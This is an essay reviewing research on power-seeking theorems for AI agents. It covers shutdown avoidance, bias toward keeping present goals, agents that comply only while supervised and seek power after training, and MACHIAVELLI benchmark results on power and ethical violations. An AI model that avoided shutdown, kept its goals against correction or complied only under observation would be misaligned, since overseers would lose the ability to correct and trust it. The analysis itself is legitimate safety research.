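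One agent's power also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings she named, so each has complete power over the order. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues, as Thorstad does, that an agent won't necessarily pursue what would help it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. He complains that "the agent will be incentivised" can mean either that something would help the agent or that the agent would pursue it, and that people argue for the first and then conclude the second.

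Prohibitions widen this gap because they often make power harder to gain without changing its value, as the ten-step detour to Expand did.

### Relabeled goals as a guide to real ones

Thorstad next objects that a designer could easily remove the threat described in the theorems. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available elsewhere, so by the theorems agents will tend to enter it.

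A defender of the theorems could accept this, and the problem would then have a simple fix. She could also reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but thinks it gives up the state-counting style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

In the running example, if Stop led to 20 dream states with independent rewards, it would be best for 20 of every 28 goals, or 71 percent. If all 20 had the same reward, Stop would be best for only one goal in nine, as before. Likewise, if the six end states beyond Expand all had the same reward, the agent would have only four distinct outcomes to choose from, and Expand would be best for a quarter of goals, Modest for half and Stop for a quarter.

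Prohibitions also have less effect when outcomes have similar rewards. When the rewards were independent, banning five of Expand's six exits made Expand less likely to be optimal than Modest. If all six exits have the same reward, the ban changes nothing, because the remaining exit is just as good.

A defender of the theorems can say that most goals worth considering distinguish between outcomes in the world but not between ways of counting sheep. That seems to me to describe the goals people would train, but it is a claim about which goals are likely, and the theorems were supposed to hold without such claims.

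Thorstad's third objection is that we can't infer how an agent will behave from facts about shuffled versions of its goals. In his example, an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most ways of shuffling these values among the states would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The shuffled values are relevant to its behavior only if it could easily have ended up with them.

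Thorstad values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doubts that a different upbringing could easily have reversed these values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of possible orderings that rank a crime highest from one-half to three-quarters, but it hardly makes him more likely to have become a criminal.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), a working paper with an earlier version of his critique, calls the general complaint designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build an agent, so they show at most that designers should use some judgment. The paper also objects that many theorems describe agents without much moral understanding or motivation, although existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, which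 he calls far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim is to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. This is evidence that the model could recognize and state the relevant moral reasons, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real options and a long task.

Most goals still favor Modest over Stop for an agent that perfectly obeys a ban on Expand, so the result about shutdown does not depend on leaving out that moral constraint.

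In his reply to the critics, Tarsney agrees that the argument for catastrophe needs a further premise about training. The premise is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before deploying an agent, that they have removed a tendency most goals would produce. He writes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent had such a tendency would be "more than enough to worry about". But he doesn't defend the premise, and he considers it unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard.

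In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith notes that evolution often selected for power-seeking in humans, whereas AI developers would be trying to train it out. He allows that this training may not be very difficult, but he still expects power-seeking by default in systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives.

### Random desires and what they favor

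Gallow grants Bostrom that an agent's desires might be random and asks what would follow. He represents desires by giving each way the world could turn out a number, drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. In a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Comparing acts two at a time therefore shows no bias toward survival, resources or anything else.

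When there are three or more acts, a bias appears toward those that leave less to chance. An act's expected utility is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If the values are drawn from normal distributions with standard deviation σ, the expected utility has standard deviation

σ · √(Σ P(*W*)²),

where P(*W*) is the probability of outcome *W* if the agent performs the act. This is σ for an act with a certain result, and about 0.71σ for an act with two equally likely results. An act whose value varies more is more likely to be the best one, and also more likely to be the worst.

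The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 percent of being chosen. He also proves that if the agent's possible outcomes include which act it chose, each of *n* acts has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n* − 1), which is 25 percent for three acts.

Agents that make decisions in several stages are biased toward choices that allow more choices later. Gallow describes an agent that each day can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. It will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to be better than every later one. The running example has the same structure. With independent rewards for the nine end states, Gallow's approach gives 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9, as the theorems do.

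He disagrees about what this advantage represents, because a bias toward options that allow more later choices need not favor options that guarantee them. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying and the same decision again if it survives. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible decisions. A future without people might also offer fewer choices, because other people's decisions often force us to make new ones.

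Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's present desires, which supports Bostrom. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change its desires so that it will certainly choose *a*. Because the agent may also care about the change itself, choosing *a* after changing is a third outcome, distinct from choosing *a* or *b* with its present desires. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of the other two. If the three values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, keeping its desires is best with probability 2/3.

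The bias against chance can weaken a constrained agent's incentive to seek power, because honest ways of gaining power often depend on other people, whose responses are hard to predict. Suppose a rule requires the agent to rely on other people's cooperation, so that each of the six exits beyond Expand leads to one of two equally likely outcomes, with a different pair for each exit. If rewards are independent and normally distributed, the share of goals that favor Expand falls from 67 to about 53 percent, although the agent still has six exits.

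Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also warns that "more likely than the alternatives" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

### Agents that don't maximize

Real systems don't find optimal policies in complex environments. Turner and Tadepalli show that the theorems don't need them to. They consider any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome with some probability. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if *n* rearrangements of θ satisfy three conditions:

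1. Whenever θ makes *A* more likely than *B*, each rearranged setting makes *B* more likely than *A*.
2. The rearranged settings are among those the procedure may have.
3. Different rearrangements never produce the same setting.

When the conditions hold, every orbit has at least *n* times as many settings that favor *B* as favor *A*. The proof uses the swap of labels described earlier and does not require the agent to choose the best outcome. An agent that picks an outcome at random meets the conditions if *B* is larger, but one that always picks the same member of *A* does not, because no setting changes its choice.

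A satisficer, an agent that settles for anything good enough, may or may not be retargetable. One kind picks at random among the end states whose reward exceeds some threshold, or among all nine if none does. It favors Stop over Expand only when Stop's end state exceeds the threshold and none of the six beyond Expand does. Swapping Stop's reward with any one of those six makes the agent favor Expand instead, so at least six times as many reward settings favor Expand as favor Stop. With independent rewards, this satisficer chooses the three actions with probabilities 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9, as a maximizer does.

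By contrast, a satisficer that considers Stop first and takes the first acceptable result stops half the time and expands only about one time in eight, given uniformly distributed rewards and a threshold of 0.5. When all nine end states are acceptable, it stops no matter how we rearrange the rewards, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The order in which an agent considers its options can therefore do more than a list of prohibitions to make it accept shutdown.

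Turner and Tadepalli illustrate retargetability in learning systems with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects items from different rooms and rewards are rare. DQN, an older learning algorithm, can't train a player to leave the first room, so rewards for items elsewhere can't affect what it learns, and it isn't retargetable toward leaving. A better algorithm that explores three more rooms can find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If the player it trains stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two items' values makes the player leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from being able to train agents for many tasks.

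Training may enforce a constraint by making the agent refuse a forbidden action under every setting. The agent then can't be retargeted toward that action, but it may still be retargeted among the permitted ones. With two of Expand's exits banned, the random satisficer has four suitable swaps left, so at least four times as many settings favor Expand as favor Stop. Training may instead rule out certain goals. If developers reject every goal that values shutdown less than its alternatives, the swaps produce goals that the agent can't have. The second condition then fails, and the theorem no longer predicts that the agent will avoid shutdown.

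A mask that applies during training also limits exploration. An agent that never takes a forbidden route doesn't experience the rewards at its end, much as DQN never experiences the other rooms. But unlike DQN, the agent may be able to use what it has learned elsewhere to work out where the route leads.

### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the objection that trained agents' goals are far from random. Training rules out goals that don't fit the agent's behavior in training, but usually many others remain. The paper calls the remaining reward functions the training-compatible goal set. In CoinRun, a game where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit the agent's behavior. When testers moved the coin, the agent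 ignored it and ran to the end.

Now suppose the agent reaches a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Neither the shutdown state nor anything else it can reach occurred in training, so rewards in those states could be exchanged without affecting how well the goal fits the training record. Shutdown gives its reward only once, but the agent can return to some other states repeatedly. If there are *n* reachable states that a patient enough agent would expect to visit more than once, after discounting, then at least

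*n*/(*n* + 1)

of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. In a new situation with eight other end states two steps away, all eight count when γ is above 0.5, and the share is at least 8/9.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, which training selects at random from the goals compatible with its training. They also assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent cares enough about the future, that the numbers of states and actions are finite, and that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new situation. Thorstad argues that as systems learn from a wider range of environments, they have less room to learn a badly wrong goal, and that the known examples of such goals mostly involve simple agents. This objection applies most to the assumption about unreachable training states, since broad training leaves fewer situations that are new in every respect.

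What the result implies for an agent trained to obey a constraint depends on what it learned:

- If it learned a mask that also applies in new situations, we count only the permitted states. With two exits banned, six of the eight remain, and at least 6/7 of compatible goals avoid shutdown by permitted means.
- If it learned only that forbidden acts led to low reward in familiar states, its record says nothing about new ones. The share is still at least 8/9, but the agent may now use routes that the designers meant to forbid.
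- If it often practiced shutting down, the shutdown state is part of the training record. Exchanging its reward with another could then make the goal incompatible with that record, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how a capable system with misaligned goals might comply only while it expects its supervisors to penalize violations. It would earn high reward in training, which would reinforce the goals that led it to comply, and it would seek power more openly once it detected that training was over. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it explains why a clean training record can't show that an agent has a side constraint, because an agent that was only avoiding penalties would produce the same record.

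### Where power can be ranked

Even for a perfectly rational agent with random goals, the theory sometimes doesn't determine which choice is more likely. Tarsney shows why in a general model of decisions that end in a finite number of outcomes. He treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can give those outcomes. In the strongest sense, one position gives more power than another if it allows small shifts toward any outcome from every mixture of outcomes the weaker position allows. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes then prefers the stronger position.

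Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivially true. Tarsney concedes that this result is elementary, but he thinks it is informative, because an agent that strictly prefers a position will give something up or take some risk to get it. If a stronger position were worth 1 to the agent and a weaker one 0.6, it would accept up to a 40 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

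Real choices rarely extend an agent's options in every direction. Most close off something, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all and still predict, for every kind of random goal he allows, which of two options an agent is more likely to take. Take ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it choose one outcome to have a probability of 3/12, while each of the rest has 1/12. The better position depends on how hard the agent is to please:

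| The agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the position that protects it against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which position gives more power, in a sense that predicts behavior, unless we know which kind of goal is more common.

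The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Convergence is therefore most predictive for agents with a good chance of getting such power. It is much less predictive in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and may deprive the agent of things it wants, such as a quiet private life.

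Tarsney doesn't draw out what this implies for constraints. Suppose the running example had a fourth action, Control, that gives access to all nine end states. In the long run, Control would be at least as good as any other action for every goal, including any that training might produce. Thorstad's objection about relabeled goals doesn't apply here, because the comparison doesn't depend on counting goals.

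Now suppose a rule forbids Control. The remaining actions, Expand and Modest, share no end states, and Expand is better for three-quarters of random goals. But an agent trained to want one of Modest's two outcomes should choose Modest every time. The rule removes the most dangerous option and also the only prediction that held for every goal. We therefore need to know more about a constrained agent's goal than an unconstrained agent's to predict what it will do.

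Tarsney briefly considers agents that are averse to power-seeking itself. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so the two may roughly cancel out, leaving power favored on balance. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent trained to observe limits, because the training makes the aversion more likely.

### Power and violations in text-based games

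MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, scores power and ethical violations separately. It contains 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenarios, and choices that involve acts such as deception, killing or stealing are labeled. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical safeguards achieved their goals best in the original tests and behaved unethically most often. GPT-4 showed a sharp trade-off between ethical behavior and success.

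In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a newer comparison on ten of the games. The benchmark measures power by adding up an agent's physical energy, money, social influence and effects on others' well-being. Mujtaba and colleagues scaled the scores, but not the game points, so that an agent that chooses at random gets 100. A power score of 150 therefore means 50% more power than the random agent has.

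| Agent | Game points | Power | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward only | 29.7 | 164 | 162 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained for reward, then half steered by ethical classifiers | 15.6 | 96 | 100 |
| Fully steered by ethical classifiers | 11.9 | 88 | 95 |
| Language model (LLaMA 2) | 12.8 | 101 | 104 |
| Language model with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 99 | 97 |
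| Chooser that knows the true labels | 13.1 | 89 | 82 |

Training for reward alone raised power and violations by similar amounts over a random player's. The artificial conscience, a method from Pan and colleagues, lowers an action's estimated value during training if a language model predicts the action is harmful. It removed about nine-tenths of the excess in both power and violations, and the agent kept 93 percent of its points. So in these games, an agent could score well with little more power than a random player.

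We can't conclude that moral constraints reduced the incentive to gain power, because the conscience penalized power-seeking directly, along with immorality and harm to others. An agent penalized only for violations might have kept more of its power, or gained it by other means. The benchmark also measures power by the resources and influence an agent gains during a game, whereas the theorems measure it by the options an agent has.

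The steered agents come closer to a test of single prohibitions. Mujtaba and colleagues trained a classifier for each kind of act and used it to shift an agent's choices during play, without retraining the agent. Steering fully against killing cut killings to 50, compared with 162 for the agent trained only for reward. But total violations, averaged over agents steered against different kinds of violation, were still 95, so reducing one kind did little to bring the total below the level of random play.

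None of these agents avoided violations entirely, so the theory's assumption of perfect compliance is still an idealization. The classifiers missed about 10 percent of the acts they were meant to detect. Even the chooser with the true labels scored 30 for killing and 82 for violations overall, possibly because choosing the least bad option in each scenario doesn't keep an agent out of dead ends.

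The language model results are weak evidence about current systems. Mujtaba and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, a model from 2023, and it scored barely more points than random play.

The experiment therefore doesn't measure how an agent's power changes under a constraint it never violates. Measuring that would require masking every labeled violation, including any choice that leaves only violations later, and training a new agent for reward with no penalty on power. If the new agent's power score stayed near 164, the prohibitions would have changed only how it gained power. If its power score fell toward 100 while it earned about as many points, it would have needed little of the extra power to earn them by permitted means.
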